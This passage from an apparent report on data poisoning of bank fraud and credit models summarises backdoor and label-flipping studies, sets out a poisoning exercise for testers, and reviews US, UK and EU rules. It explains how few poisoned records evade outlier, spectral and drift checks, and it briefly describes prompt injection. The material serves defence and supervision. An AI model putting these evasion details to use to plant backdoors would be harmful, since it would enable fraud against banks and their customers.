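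These sums include losses that poisoning did not cause. The attacker would have stolen money even if the model had never been retrained, and planned larger thefts as time went on. The models also used each customer's recent history, so one missed transfer to a new account made the next transfer to that account look more normal even before retraining. The simulation also assumed that only the bank's model could protect a victim. In practice, many victims would complain within two months, and each complaint would correct a label. A bank can wait longer before it accepts undisputed payments as legitimate, but its model will then be slower to learn about recent behaviour.

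The number of records an attacker needs varies greatly. Kühlem and colleagues, most of whom worked at the German insurer Debeka, tested decision-tree models and neural networks on two public insurance datasets. In models trained on 11,123 records to predict health-insurance claims, one false record was enough to halve the prediction for an identical applicant, while the overall error hardly changed. In models trained on 12,335 records to detect vehicle-insurance fraud, an attacker usually needed at least 200 copies of a false record to make that record pass as legitimate. Removing duplicates would have stopped this attack. When the copies varied, as real claims do, even 1,000 of them had little effect on the decision-tree model.

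Kühlem and colleagues suspect that the claims data was easier to attack because it had fewer fields and several influential ones with rare values. The decision-tree fraud model also became far easier to manipulate when they made it much more complex. A bank that makes its model more complex for a small gain in accuracy should therefore repeat its poisoning tests.

Automated training services may not detect poisoned data. Tajalli and colleagues poisoned 2% of the records in five datasets to plant a backdoor, then gave the datasets to Google's AutoML service. The backdoor worked on 97 to 100% of triggered inputs, and the service gave no warning. One dataset contained card payments, and there the trigger made the model classify payments as fraudulent. An attacker could use such a backdoor to flood investigators with false alarms.

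Crude label errors can do a lot of damage too. A survey by Zeng and colleagues cites an experiment by Kure and others in which flipping 5% of the labels in an insurance dataset cut the share of frauds the model caught from 88% to 47%. A bank would see this drop if it measured that share on reliable data, but overall accuracy could hide it. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), 48 false labels, 0.5% of the training set, made a vehicle classifier mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up about 3% of the examples, so misclassifying all of them could not lower accuracy by more than about three percentage points. Likewise, if 1% of payments are fraudulent, a model that starts to miss all of them loses at most one percentage point of accuracy.

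False labels can distort some newer models' predictions without any retraining. TabPFN, a pre-trained model for tables, reads labelled records as examples each time it makes a prediction. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that in most cases where an attack worked, three false rows carried enough weight to decide the prediction by themselves. A bank using such a model would have to check labels before they enter the table of examples, because there is no monthly retraining when false ones could be caught.

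### A poisoning exercise in seven steps

The two insurance datasets gave such different results that a bank needs a poisoning exercise to find its own limit.

1. The testers decide who the attacker is and what the attacker wants. They might choose a group of account holders who want certain fraudulent transfers to pass. They list the fields this group controls, such as the amount, the time and the payment reference, and leave the others alone.
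2. They copy the whole pipeline into a separate environment, from the raw payments and case records to the final model. The copy has to include the removal of duplicates, the calculation of customer histories and any screening. The testers keep the list of planted records in a separate file, and no poisoned data or model leaves the environment.
3. They choose a trigger, such as a combination of amount, hour and reference that hardly ever occurs in the bank's data.
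4. They make versions of the training data with 0, 10, 50 and 250 poisoned records, each a fraud that carries the trigger and the label "legitimate". The records go in at the start of the pipeline, because a real attacker would have to get past every check. A further version contains 250 triggered frauds with correct labels, to separate the effect of the false labels from that of the extra records.
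5. They retrain the model on each version several times with different random settings, since results can vary from run to run.
6. They measure the attack success rate, which here is the share of triggered frauds in a separate test set that the model lets through. They also measure clean accuracy, the share of ordinary frauds caught, the number of planted records that screening caught, and the number of genuine records it wrongly flagged.
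7. They compare the results with limits that the bank set before the exercise.

The numbers in this table are illustrative and do not come from a real bank:

| Poisoned records | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Ordinary frauds caught | Planted records caught | Genuine records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 95.0% | 92% | – | 600 |
| 10 | 9% | 95.0% | 92% | 1 | 600 |
| 50 | 38% | 95.0% | 92% | 9 | 610 |
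| 250 | 67% | 94.9% | 91% | 170 | 640 |

The attack success rate is 7% even without poisoning because the clean model misses some frauds. Suppose the bank allows this rate to rise by at most five points, the share of ordinary frauds caught to fall by at most one point, and screening to flag at most 1,000 genuine records. It also requires screening to catch at least half of the planted records. With 250 planted records, the bank would meet every requirement except the one on attack success. Screening caught 68% of them, but the remaining 80 were enough to create a working backdoor. With ten planted records, screening caught only one, but the attack still failed.

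With 400 triggered frauds in the test set, the standard error of a 7% success rate is about 1.3 percentage points. A much smaller test set would make it hard to tell a five-point rise from chance.

The attack success rate of the retrained model should count for more than the number of falsely labelled records caught. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) compared ways of finding false labels in image data. On two of four pairs of image classes, one method ranked the false labels better than its rival, but its attack success rate after retraining was more than twice as high. Beyond a certain point, removing more false labels did not weaken the attack further.

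The testers should also try more than one attack, such as false disputes or a slow build-up over several months. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) found that training loan models against one evasion attack gave little protection against other types. In a second round, the testers should know how the screening works and try to evade it. The label check that did best in Dey and Islam's ordinary tests was the first to fail against an attacker who knew about it.

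### Test design in FraudBench

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) showed that the design of a test can change its result. The benchmark measures evasion, not poisoning. The clearest example uses records from the lending platform Lending Club and a neural network that predicts which borrowers will default.

The first attack was free to change any field. It adjusted the loan amount, the interest rate and the monthly instalment separately, although a formula connects them. For a loan *L* over *t* months at a monthly interest rate *r*,

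instalment = *L* · *r*(1 + *r*)ᵗ / ((1 + *r*)ᵗ − 1)

A loan of 10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of 332.14, so a lender's system could automatically reject an application that gave 340. When the researchers discarded such impossible records after the attack, an average of only 3.7 successful ones remained.

They then recalculated the instalment after every step of the attack, and 2,071.0 successful and valid records remained. When they also restricted the attacker to fields that applicants can influence, the number rose to 2,832.3, about 11% of the loans in the test set. The attack changed about the same number of predictions in both cases, but with the restriction all of the altered records were valid.

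In an online-payments dataset, the same restriction cut the number from 93.7 to 4.3, probably because the model relied mainly on fields that customers cannot change. The ranking of models also reversed, with a neural network first under an unrestricted attack and XGBoost first once the researchers had discarded the invalid records.

The figure of 3.7 is therefore evidence that the attack was bad at producing valid applications, not that the model was safe. The figure of 2,832.3 is not a forecast of losses, because the attacker had full access to the model and the test set its limits on changes in statistical units, not by what the changes would cost a fraudster.

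If the testers in a poisoning exercise plant impossible records, the bank's validation rules will reject them all, and the bank will learn nothing about an attacker whose records pass those rules. Each planted record therefore has to satisfy the rules.

### Screening the data and watching for change

The simplest safeguard is to record who set each label and on what evidence. If the bank comes to distrust one source, it can find and remove all of that source's labels. But comparing averages between sources will miss small manipulations. Suppose an investigator handles 1,000 alerts a month, of which about 800 are normally false alarms. If the investigator also closes 20 true alerts as false alarms, the total rises to 820. The standard deviation from chance alone is about 13, so an increase of 20 would hardly stand out. If a colleague re-examines a random tenth of the closed alerts, the chance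 of including at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

Outlier tests look for records that differ from the rest, so they help find data-entry errors, but a careful attacker imitates ordinary records. Paladini and colleagues found that two kinds of anomaly detection brought no consistent benefit, because the frauds resembled the victims' normal payments. Tajalli and colleagues tried two common outlier tests on census data with 520 poisoned records. One flagged 520 clean records and none of the poisoned ones. The other flagged 94 poisoned records, but also 14,204 of the 25,528 clean ones.

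The weakness of spectral tests is that they examine an internal representation the model learned from the labels under suspicion. Dey and Islam measured the effect by running the same test on two representations of the same images. The test scored an AUC of 0.546, barely better than guessing, with the poisoned model's own representation, and 0.967 with one from a public model that had not been trained on the labels. Banks have no obvious public equivalent for payments, but they could train a representation on transactions without using the fraud labels.

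Deleting suspicious records can also remove much of the training data. The strongest published defence in the same study stopped one attack only by removing 20% of every class. In the Italian bank's data, that would remove about 970 of 4,850 frauds. The defence also bases the number of deletions on the number of poisoned records, which no bank knows. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) warned that a wrong estimate can hurt a model's performance, especially when there is no attack.

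A trusted reference set consists of payments whose labels the bank has confirmed independently, for instance by contacting customers. The bank can test each new model on this set before release and use it to estimate how many of its ordinary labels are wrong. The set has to be recent, since old payments contain no examples of new frauds. It also has to be large. If 55 to 113 of 475,767 labels are false, a random sample of 10,000 has a 69 to 91% chance of containing at least one.

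Data attribution estimates how much each training record contributed to a prediction, for example by calculating how the prediction would change if the model were trained without that record. It is most useful once the bank knows of a fraud the model missed. An analyst can then examine the records that pushed the model towards "legitimate" and check who labelled them. But if 50 almost identical records have the same effect, removing any one of them changes very little, and each may get a low score, so the analyst has to test similar records as a group.

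Drift monitoring compares this month's data with earlier data. Lenders often use the population stability index,

PSI = Σ (*aᵢ* − *eᵢ*) ln(*aᵢ*/*eᵢ*)

where *eᵢ* is the share of records that used to fall into category *i* and *aᵢ* is the share now. Analysts commonly start to investigate at about 0.1. If 50 poisoned records in a month of 100,000 all fall into a category that normally has 100, its share rises from 0.10 to 0.15%, but this adds only about 0.0002 to the index. The index is good at detecting broad changes in customers or products, and will almost never detect a small backdoor.

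An attacker can also poison the model a little at each retraining. In a simulation cited in the survey by Zeng and colleagues, the model's error rate was 0.21% after five rounds, 0.73% after ten and 30% after fifteen. A bank that compares each model only with its predecessor might accept each of the early changes. It should also compare the new model with a fixed version from, say, a year ago, though it will then have to investigate more changes with innocent causes.

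Regular retraining will not reliably remove a backdoor either. When Tajalli and colleagues changed part of the census data and retrained their models, the attack success rate fell to 19% in one neural network but stayed at 99% in another.

Paladini and colleagues had more success with a defence that changes what the model learns. They took real payments and changed details such as the recipient's account and the internet address, but kept the amount and time. When the model failed to recognise an altered payment, they labelled it "fraud" and added it to the training set. Against an attacker who knew nothing about the model, this cut average losses by 6 to 99%, depending on the model. It worked better on the attacker's first attempts than on later ones, after some frauds had entered the training data. False alarms rose by 13 to 83%. A bank that wrongly flags 5,000 payments a day would wrongly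 flag about 670 to 4,100 more.

### A vote among 100 sub-models

Unlike these tools, partitioned training can guarantee that a limited number of poisoned records will not change a decision. The bank divides its training data into 100 separate parts, trains one sub-model on each, and decides on each payment by a majority vote of the sub-models. Because each record belongs to only one part, altering it can change at most one vote.

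Suppose 70 sub-models vote to block a payment and 30 vote to allow it. Every vote that changes sides reduces the majority of 40 by two. With 19 altered records the worst possible result is 51 to 49, and the bank still blocks the payment. With 20 it is 50 to 50, so the decision stands if the bank blocks payments when there is a tie. It takes at least 21 altered records to reverse the decision. In general, if *n*₁ sub-models vote for the winning decision and *n*₂ against it, and ties go to the winner, the number of altered records that cannot change the result is

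(*n*₁ − *n*₂) / 2

rounded down. The guarantee holds whatever the altered records contain, and it covers payments with a trigger. A vote of 55 to 45 is safe against only five altered records, however. The guarantee also says nothing about evasion, or about whether the original decision was right.

The guarantee also depends on keeping the parts separate. If the bank assigns records to parts by their contents, an attacker who changes a record may move it from one part to another and affect two votes, which halves the number of altered records the guarantee covers. Assigning each record by a fixed number avoids this. Customer histories are a more serious problem, because one false label can affect how the pipeline describes the same customer's later payments. The bank can keep each customer's payments together in one part, but the guarantee is then measured in altered customers instead of altered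 records. The 30 victims in the Italian simulation would fall into about 26 different parts on average, too many for the result of a 70-to-30 vote to be guaranteed.

Each sub-model learns from only 1% of the data, which would be about 49 frauds in the Italian dataset. Voting evens out some of the random errors that such small samples cause, but it cannot detect patterns that most sub-models never see. If the bank has 60 examples of a new kind of fraud, only about 45 of the 100 sub-models will receive any of them, which is too few for a majority.

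A better way of dividing the data would not remove this drawback. If 20 poisoned records cannot change a vote, neither can 20 genuine examples of a new fraud, and new frauds are the main reason for retraining every month. Using fewer parts would give each sub-model more frauds to learn from but weaken the protection against poisoning. With 20 parts, each sub-model would see about 243 frauds, but a vote of 14 to 6 would be safe against only four altered records.

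The bank can measure the loss by training a single model and a partitioned one on the same data and comparing the share of frauds each catches. If the loss is too large, it can keep the single model for everyday decisions and have an investigator review payments that the single model allows but the partitioned model's vote would block. The investigator will see more false alarms, but a backdoor that needs only a few poisoned records would no longer be enough to get a payment through without review.

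## Bank model risk guidance in the United States and the United Kingdom

Poisoning exercises and partitioned training cost money, so a bank's managers will want to know whether their supervisor expects them. For large American banks, the main text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April 2026 as letter SR 26-2, together with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It replaced SR 11-7, the standard guidance since 2011. The agencies do not mention attackers, poisoning or tampering anywhere in the new guidance's twelve pages.

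The change also left examiners with less detail to draw on. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with the guidance as Bulletin 2026-13, withdrew the agency's examination handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models.

### Scope and force of the American guidance

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into estimates. This definition covers a lender's credit model and a fraud model that a bank retrains every month. It excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software that does not apply such theories. Much of the code that collects, cleans and labels training records is rule-based, so a bank could leave it out of its model inventory, even though false records get in at this stage.

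A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions with little supervision, from the guidance because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must decide on controls for these systems through their own risk management. A bank that fine-tunes a language model for customer service therefore gets no specific help against the attacks that Souly and colleagues demonstrated. The guidance is less clear about systems that combine covered and excluded models. If a language model summarises an applicant's bank statements and a credit model uses the summary, the guidance covers the credit model, but the agencies don't explain how to treat the language model.

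The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that have many complex models or do business outside traditional community banking. A small lender that buys its only credit model from a vendor may depend on that vendor as much as a large bank would, but has less reason to think the guidance concerns it.

Even large banks need not follow the guidance. The agencies write that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", though a footnote adds that they may still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner who learns that a bank has never looked for poisoned records therefore cannot criticise it simply for departing from the guidance, and would have to show that the omission was unsafe or unsound.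 This would be easier after a loss but hard before one, because most banks probably make the same omission and there is no public record of a poisoned credit model.

### Effective challenge, data review and validation

A bank's rating of a model determines how much scrutiny the model gets. Under the guidance, the rating depends on the model's inherent risk and its materiality. Inherent risk includes the model's complexity and the quality of its inputs, while materiality reflects its purpose and its importance to the bank's decisions. Whether outsiders can influence the training data is not a separate factor. A bank may judge a small model immaterial and do little more than record it and monitor its performance, even if any customer can submit records to it. The Federal Reserve and its partners define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. This definition covers bad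 loans approved with a trigger, but it fits less well when a vendor has put someone on a secret blacklist, because refusing one good customer costs the bank almost nothing.

The agencies come closest to describing the effects of poisoning when they discuss aggregate risk. They ask banks to consider what could affect several models at once, including reliance on common data. A supervisor could use this passage to ask which models were trained on a credit bureau's file and what would happen if that file were corrupt.

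The agencies ask for "appropriate expertise" for effective challenge. If a model learns from outsiders' records, a supervisor could argue that such expertise includes knowing how an outsider would falsify them. But the agencies describe what validators need as "technical knowledge and modeling expertise". A bank could meet that description with a team of statisticians who have never built or searched for a backdoor.

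The agencies list a critical assessment of data quality, relevance and inputs among the tests that developers may carry out, and validators later assess how the developers selected the data. Here too, a demanding supervisor could ask who set each label, what evidence they had, and who could have changed the label since. But the agencies don't ask for provenance or raise the possibility that someone chose the values in a record to deceive the model. The 1,000 poisoned loans in the earlier example would have passed an ordinary quality check.

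Validation is meant to establish whether a model performs as expected, and a backdoored model does so on nearly every input. The agencies suggest measuring which features drive the model's decisions, but this would probably reveal little about a backdoor, since Pleiter and colleagues found that poisoning hardly changed such measures. The agencies also suggest benchmarking against a second model, which could reveal more if the bank trained that model on independent data. An analyst could look for an unusual combination of values among the applicants on whom the two models disagree, though this works only if some of those applicants used the trigger.

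A supervisor who wanted banks to run poisoning exercises would find the best support in another sentence of the guidance, which describes sound validation as identifying a model's limitations and errors. If 50 false records are enough to make a fraud model pass certain transfers, that is a limitation the bank can measure. The same sentence could justify asking for a search of the weights. But the guidance does not advise banks to look for limitations of this kind.

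The agencies also write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review, not on how the bank organises its risk function. A bank can therefore lend a security engineer to the validation team or hire an outside laboratory without creating a new unit. But it may also rely on reviewers who are close to the developers, and developers who fear embarrassment over a contaminated dataset have a reason not to look for contamination. The agencies mention misaligned incentives between developers and validators as a possible conflict of interest, but they leave it to each bank to deal with.

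How often a bank validates a model after its first use depends partly on how often and how much the model changes, but the agencies do not specify when a retrained version counts as changed. A bank could treat monthly retraining of a fraud model as routine and validate the model once a year, which would give an attacker up to twelve retraining runs between reviews.

### Monitoring and vendor models

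The agencies' list of changes to watch for under ongoing monitoring includes new products and market conditions, and every change on it can happen without anyone trying to deceive the bank. A team that follows the list will watch for broad shifts in the data, but a small backdoor barely changes the usual measures of drift.

The guidance suggests that a monitoring plan may include procedures for responding to problems before and after approval. A supervisor could ask what staff should do under those procedures if they suspect tampering, such as whether they should preserve the training data before retraining and which earlier version of the model they should return to. If the procedures cover only recalibration, the bank could destroy evidence of tampering while repairing the model.

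The agencies are more specific about vendor products, in which they include third-party data, parameter values and complete models. The guidance therefore covers a credit bureau's file and a set of pre-trained weights as well as a finished scoring system. Sound practice includes understanding how the vendor designed the model and what data it used for development. A supervisor could read this as a reason to ask for training records, or for the right to repeat the training. Banks that customise a vendor's model should also evaluate the adjustments during validation, and this evaluation could cover poisoning during fine-tuning.

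But if a vendor keeps these details secret, the agencies say only that the principles still apply, and they recommend monitoring and outcomes analysis to check that the model is accurate and reliable. A dishonest vendor like Snoogle could pass both checks until its customers began to use the backdoor. The guidance allows outside parties to validate a vendor's product, so several banks could share a specialist laboratory, but the agencies don't describe what it should test.

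### A request for information and a framework for examiners

When the agencies issued the guidance, they planned a joint request for information "in the near future". The OCC said the request would cover model risk management generally and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic systems. A Reuters report of 12 June, published by CNA as *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, still described the request as a plan. The agencies do not appear to have published it by early December 2026, so its questions remain unknown.

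The FDIC has separately asked for comments on its examinations of banks' information technology. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the topics of the agency's questions include software patching, ransomware and the response to AI threats. These are mostly matters for a bank's security team.

Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) quotes the OCC's spring risk report, which lists "data privacy and data poisoning issues" among the challenges of more advanced AI. On 4 November the OCC (2026) issued a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI (which US agencies now call "Super Intelligence"). The framework's sixteen components include extensions to model risk management, data governance, vendor risk, cybersecurity, testing and independent challenge.

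Parts of the framework could support questions about manipulation. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC thinks validation at one point in time may be insufficient if updates, prompts or third-party modifications change a system's behaviour. The same reasoning applies to a fraud model that learns from new labels each month. Steptoe also describes concerns about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Prompt injection attacks a model in use, so a bank could defend against it well and still have no way to find poisoned training data.

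Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists provenance, meaning whether a bank relies on its own models or on third parties, among the factors that examiners may consider. This is useful to know first, but it does not establish who supplied or altered the training data.

The framework has no more force than the April guidance. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) points out that the OCC mostly writes about what a bank "may" or "could" do, and that the framework creates no new supervisory expectations. The framework applies more to generative and agentic systems, while the April guidance still covers other models. A lender that uses decision trees is therefore still mainly subject to the April guidance, which does not mention poisoning.

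Examiners can also ask about topics the guidance omits. CNA reported in June that examiners had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and to explain how they oversee vendors. By October, examiners were also asking whether banks used Chinese-developed technology and how banks controlled autonomous agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). A bank that can answer the question about Chinese technology has at least traced where its models came from. Neither report describes examiners asking whether a bank could detect poisoned data.

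### The Prudential Regulation Authority's SS1/23

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety and soundness of banks and insurers, has taken a more detailed approach. Its *SS1/23* (2023) took effect in May 2024 and has five principles, which are set out in full in the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks*. The PRA does not mention attacks or poisoning in the principles either, but they differ from the American guidance in several ways that matter for adversarial expertise.

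| | United States: SR 26-2 | United Kingdom: SS1/23 |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Chiefly banks with more than $30 billion in assets | UK-incorporated banks, building societies and certain investment firms that may use internal models to calculate capital requirements |
| Generative and agentic AI | Outside the guidance | No exclusion; the principles apply regardless of technology |
| Complex rule-based methods | Outside the guidance if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies them | Firms should consider applying the relevant principles if the methods are material |
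| Skills | Appropriate expertise for effective challenge | Firms document the skills needed at each stage of a model's life |
| Independence | Sufficient to remain objective; rigour matters more than structure | Separate reporting lines for validators |
| Accountability | Clear roles and responsibilities | A senior manager with overall responsibility |
| Gradual changes to a model | No specific test | Tests for material changes, including those that build up over time |

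The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) had consulted on a wider scope, but *PS6/23* (2023), its response to the consultation, limited the final policy, SS1/23, to firms with approval to use internal models for capital. This is an odd boundary for preventing manipulation, because SS1/23 does not apply to a lender that uses machine learning to approve every loan but calculates its capital with standard formulas.

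The requirement to document skills gives supervisors a more direct way to ask about adversarial expertise at the firms it covers. Firms should record the skills, experience and expertise each role requires, and internal audit should verify that validators have what they need. An auditor could ask why a fraud model that learns from customers' disputes has no reviewer who understands data poisoning. But the firm writes the list of skills itself, so if it lists only statistics, credit risk and programming, and its validators have those skills, the auditor may find nothing wrong.

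The senior manager's responsibilities may include ensuring enough resources and suitable systems to protect "data and system integrity". To a security engineer, integrity means that nobody has altered the data or system without permission. The PRA does not define the term, and a bank could satisfy a narrow reading of it with access controls and backups, which would not stop a fraudster from using their account to generate false labels through ordinary payments.

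The Prudential Regulation Authority asks firms to show that their data is suitable, representative of their customers and free of inappropriate bias. It also asks them to record interconnected data sources in the model inventory, which would help a bank trace a contaminated file. Checking that data is representative is a weak test for poisoning, because an attacker can choose records that look like those of ordinary customers.

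The PRA also wants the documentation to let an independent expert replicate a model's parameters and results, which is close to reproducible training. The standard is lower for a vendor's model, where the bank has the least control over how the model was built. In that case, the documentation need only be sufficient to validate the bank's own use of the model.

Another provision partly makes up for this. Under it, banks should satisfy themselves that vendors' models have been validated to the same standards as their own. This helps with poisoning only if a bank's internal standard includes poisoning exercises, in which case the bank can cite the provision when it asks vendors for the same evidence.

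The UK rules on changing models deal with monthly retraining better than the American guidance does. Under the UK rules, firms should test a model that adapts to new data when its changes become material over time, and compare its outputs before and after the changes with actual outcomes. A bank that does this should notice an attacker who steadily makes a fraud model worse. It would probably miss one who trains the model to pass payments with a rare combination of amount, hour and reference, because the change would affect few actual payments.

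UK authorities have added little on this point since. The PRA lists the May 2023 version of SS1/23 as current. At the Bank of England's roundtables in late 2025, most participants saw no need yet for detailed AI rules, and several praised SS1/23 as pragmatic. Some wanted supervisors to share examples of good and bad practice. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA published such examples in October 2026 without proposing new rules. The FCA found that some firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI. Those firms would need to create one before adding a poisoning exercise to it.

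### General principles or named skills

Many banks and some former regulators think general principles are enough. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA makes recommendations for AI policy, regulatory reform* (2025) describes a letter in which the American Bankers Association argued that existing rules already cover nearly all the risks of AI in banking. The association wanted the agencies to update their model risk guidance, but it favoured voluntary standards and certification for the companies that supply AI. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some tools to make sure AI systems operate safely.

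The technical evidence is a good argument against prescribing methods. If regulators had required every bank to run Spectral Signatures, banks would now be paying for a test that a newer attack usually evades, and their managers might look no further after a clean result. A percentage cap on poisoned records would have protected large datasets poorly. Regulators who named any particular tool would have to revise their rules often, whereas SR 11-7 lasted 15 years.

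Published criticism of the guidance has focused on generative and agentic AI rather than adversarial skills. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the guidance for leaving banks to sort out many AI concerns themselves. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the exclusion does not relieve banks of responsibility and notes that criminals target financial institutions more heavily than most organisations.

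The same complaint applies more strongly to poisoning, because it concerns money and staff. A head of validation who wants to hire a specialist in adversarial machine learning competes with colleagues who can cite explicit expectations. Under the American guidance, the head of validation can cite only general phrases such as "appropriate expertise", and the finance director can reply that the existing team already has it. The 2020 interviews by Kumar and colleagues suggest that concern alone does not lead organisations to hire staff, though few of the organisations were banks, and Kumar and colleagues did not test whether a regulator's request would have led them to hire.

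Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has asked the three agencies to withdraw recent policies that, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, "raise the bar for issuing and escalating supervisory criticism". Supervisors have less influence over a bank's budget when they cannot criticise the bank. Warren is concerned with cyber risk in general, but if the policies remain, adding the word "poisoning" to the guidance would have a limited effect, because a bank could still ignore it until the omission became unsafe or unsound.

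Explicit requirements can also lead to token compliance. A bank told to test for backdoors could buy a scanner, run it once on each model and file the results without learning whether it works on credit data. The money might prevent more fraud if the bank spent it on identity checks or investigators. There are few recorded attacks on training, so a regulator should hesitate before imposing the same programme on every bank.

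These objections are strong against prescribing a tool or a fixed budget, but weaker against naming the threat. The American agencies already give back-testing and benchmarking as examples without requiring either, and they could treat poisoning the same way. They could suggest that a bank estimate, for its most important models, how many false records would change a chosen decision and whether its staff would notice them. These questions would remain useful as attacks and detectors changed. The bank would have to find someone able to answer them, but a small lender could do so through a short exercise or an outside review.

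Other authorities have gone further. A draft European standard covers poisoning by name, and Singapore's guidelines address the capability of staff. In the United States, banks and researchers could propose similar wording if the agencies publish their joint request for information.

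## The EU AI Act and its draft cybersecurity standard

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law in force since August 2024, names data poisoning and model poisoning in Article 15, which sets rules for high-risk systems. These are AI systems that can seriously affect people's safety, health or fundamental rights. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15*, they must be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Their safeguards must include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attempts to manipulate the training data or the pre-trained components used in training.

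A European authority asking about poisoned records will be able to cite the law, whereas an American examiner has to derive the question from phrases such as "appropriate expertise". The European authority will still have to show that a particular measure was appropriate, and Article 15 contains no test, threshold or list of methods. A lender that trained its credit model once on its own loan book could reasonably do less than one that retrains every month on records from brokers.

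The phrase "unauthorised third parties" does not clearly cover attackers who are authorised to handle the data. The employee of a data supplier who poisons 1,000 loan records has that permission, and so did the labellers who sabotaged their work, as reported in the survey by Grosse and colleagues. The sentence that names poisoning does not limit who the attacker can be, so an authority could read it as covering insiders. A provider that relied on the narrower phrase might protect its training data against intruders but not check the people who label it.

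Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a credit model that refuses a certain group never receives data on whether its members repay. The provision concerns bias, but a lender that tracks which decisions produced which training records could also use that information to trace poisoned labels.

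### Providers and deployers

The provider is responsible for meeting Article 15, even if it had someone else develop the system and only put it into service under its own name. A bank that paid Snoogle to train a loan model and ran it under the bank's name would therefore probably be the provider, and would be responsible for a training process it never saw. If Snoogle sold the same model as a finished product under its own brand, the bank would be only a deployer, and Snoogle, as the provider, would be responsible for looking for the backdoor it had planted.

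No outside body would check Snoogle's work on a credit model before the sale, because providers of credit models assess their own compliance. A hospital that buys an AI medical device is better protected if the device needs outside certification, because the certifier must also assess it against the AI Act's requirements, including Article 15.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out lighter duties for deployers. They must use and monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. As far as they control the input data, they must also ensure that it is relevant and representative. Input data means what the system processes to reach a decision, such as a loan application, and does not include the training records.

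None of these duties explicitly covers poisoning, and monitoring based on the vendor's instructions can be no better than those instructions. If a vendor tells a bank to compare approval rates with a forecast each month, the bank can comply and still miss a backdoor. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, with a minimum of six months. A hospital or benefits agency that kept only six months of logs could lose the evidence of a trigger before anyone became suspicious.

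Under a special rule, a financial institution fulfils the AI Act's monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law, and it keeps the logs with the documents that law already requires. The Act therefore adds little to the ongoing monitoring that existing rules require of a bank that buys its credit model.

The Act requires less expertise than a specialist in adversarial machine learning would have. Deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This requirement resembles effective challenge but does not include independence. It applies to the system in use, so a loan officer who can overrule the model might satisfy it. The AI literacy provision became weaker in July 2026. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures to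 support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* lists three ways in which an institution that bought a system, instead of building its own, can become a provider:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
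- It changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk, as a bank would by adapting a general-purpose language model to assess borrowers.

The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a vendor's assessment already provides for monthly retraining by a fixed procedure, a bank that follows it probably remains a deployer. The bank's status is less clear if it adds records from a new broker, even though poisoned records may enter through that source. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, reports in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that the EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain.

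### Credit scoring, fraud detection and the new dates

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including evaluating individuals' creditworthiness or setting their credit scores, but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would exempt a system if fraud detection takes precedence over all its other intended uses, according to Mondaq. Systems for detecting money laundering normally fall outside the list, unless their provider intends them to assess creditworthiness as well.

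The fraud model that a bank retrains each month on its own outcomes is therefore outside Article 15, even though customers can influence its labels by disputing payments or staying silent. A credit model trained on loans that took years to repay is covered, but it gives outsiders fewer chances to influence its labels. There may be good reasons for the exemption that are unrelated to security, but a bank that used the Act's list to decide which models to test for poisoning would miss one of its most exposed models. If the bank feeds the fraud score into its credit model, poisoning the fraud model could also affect credit decisions.

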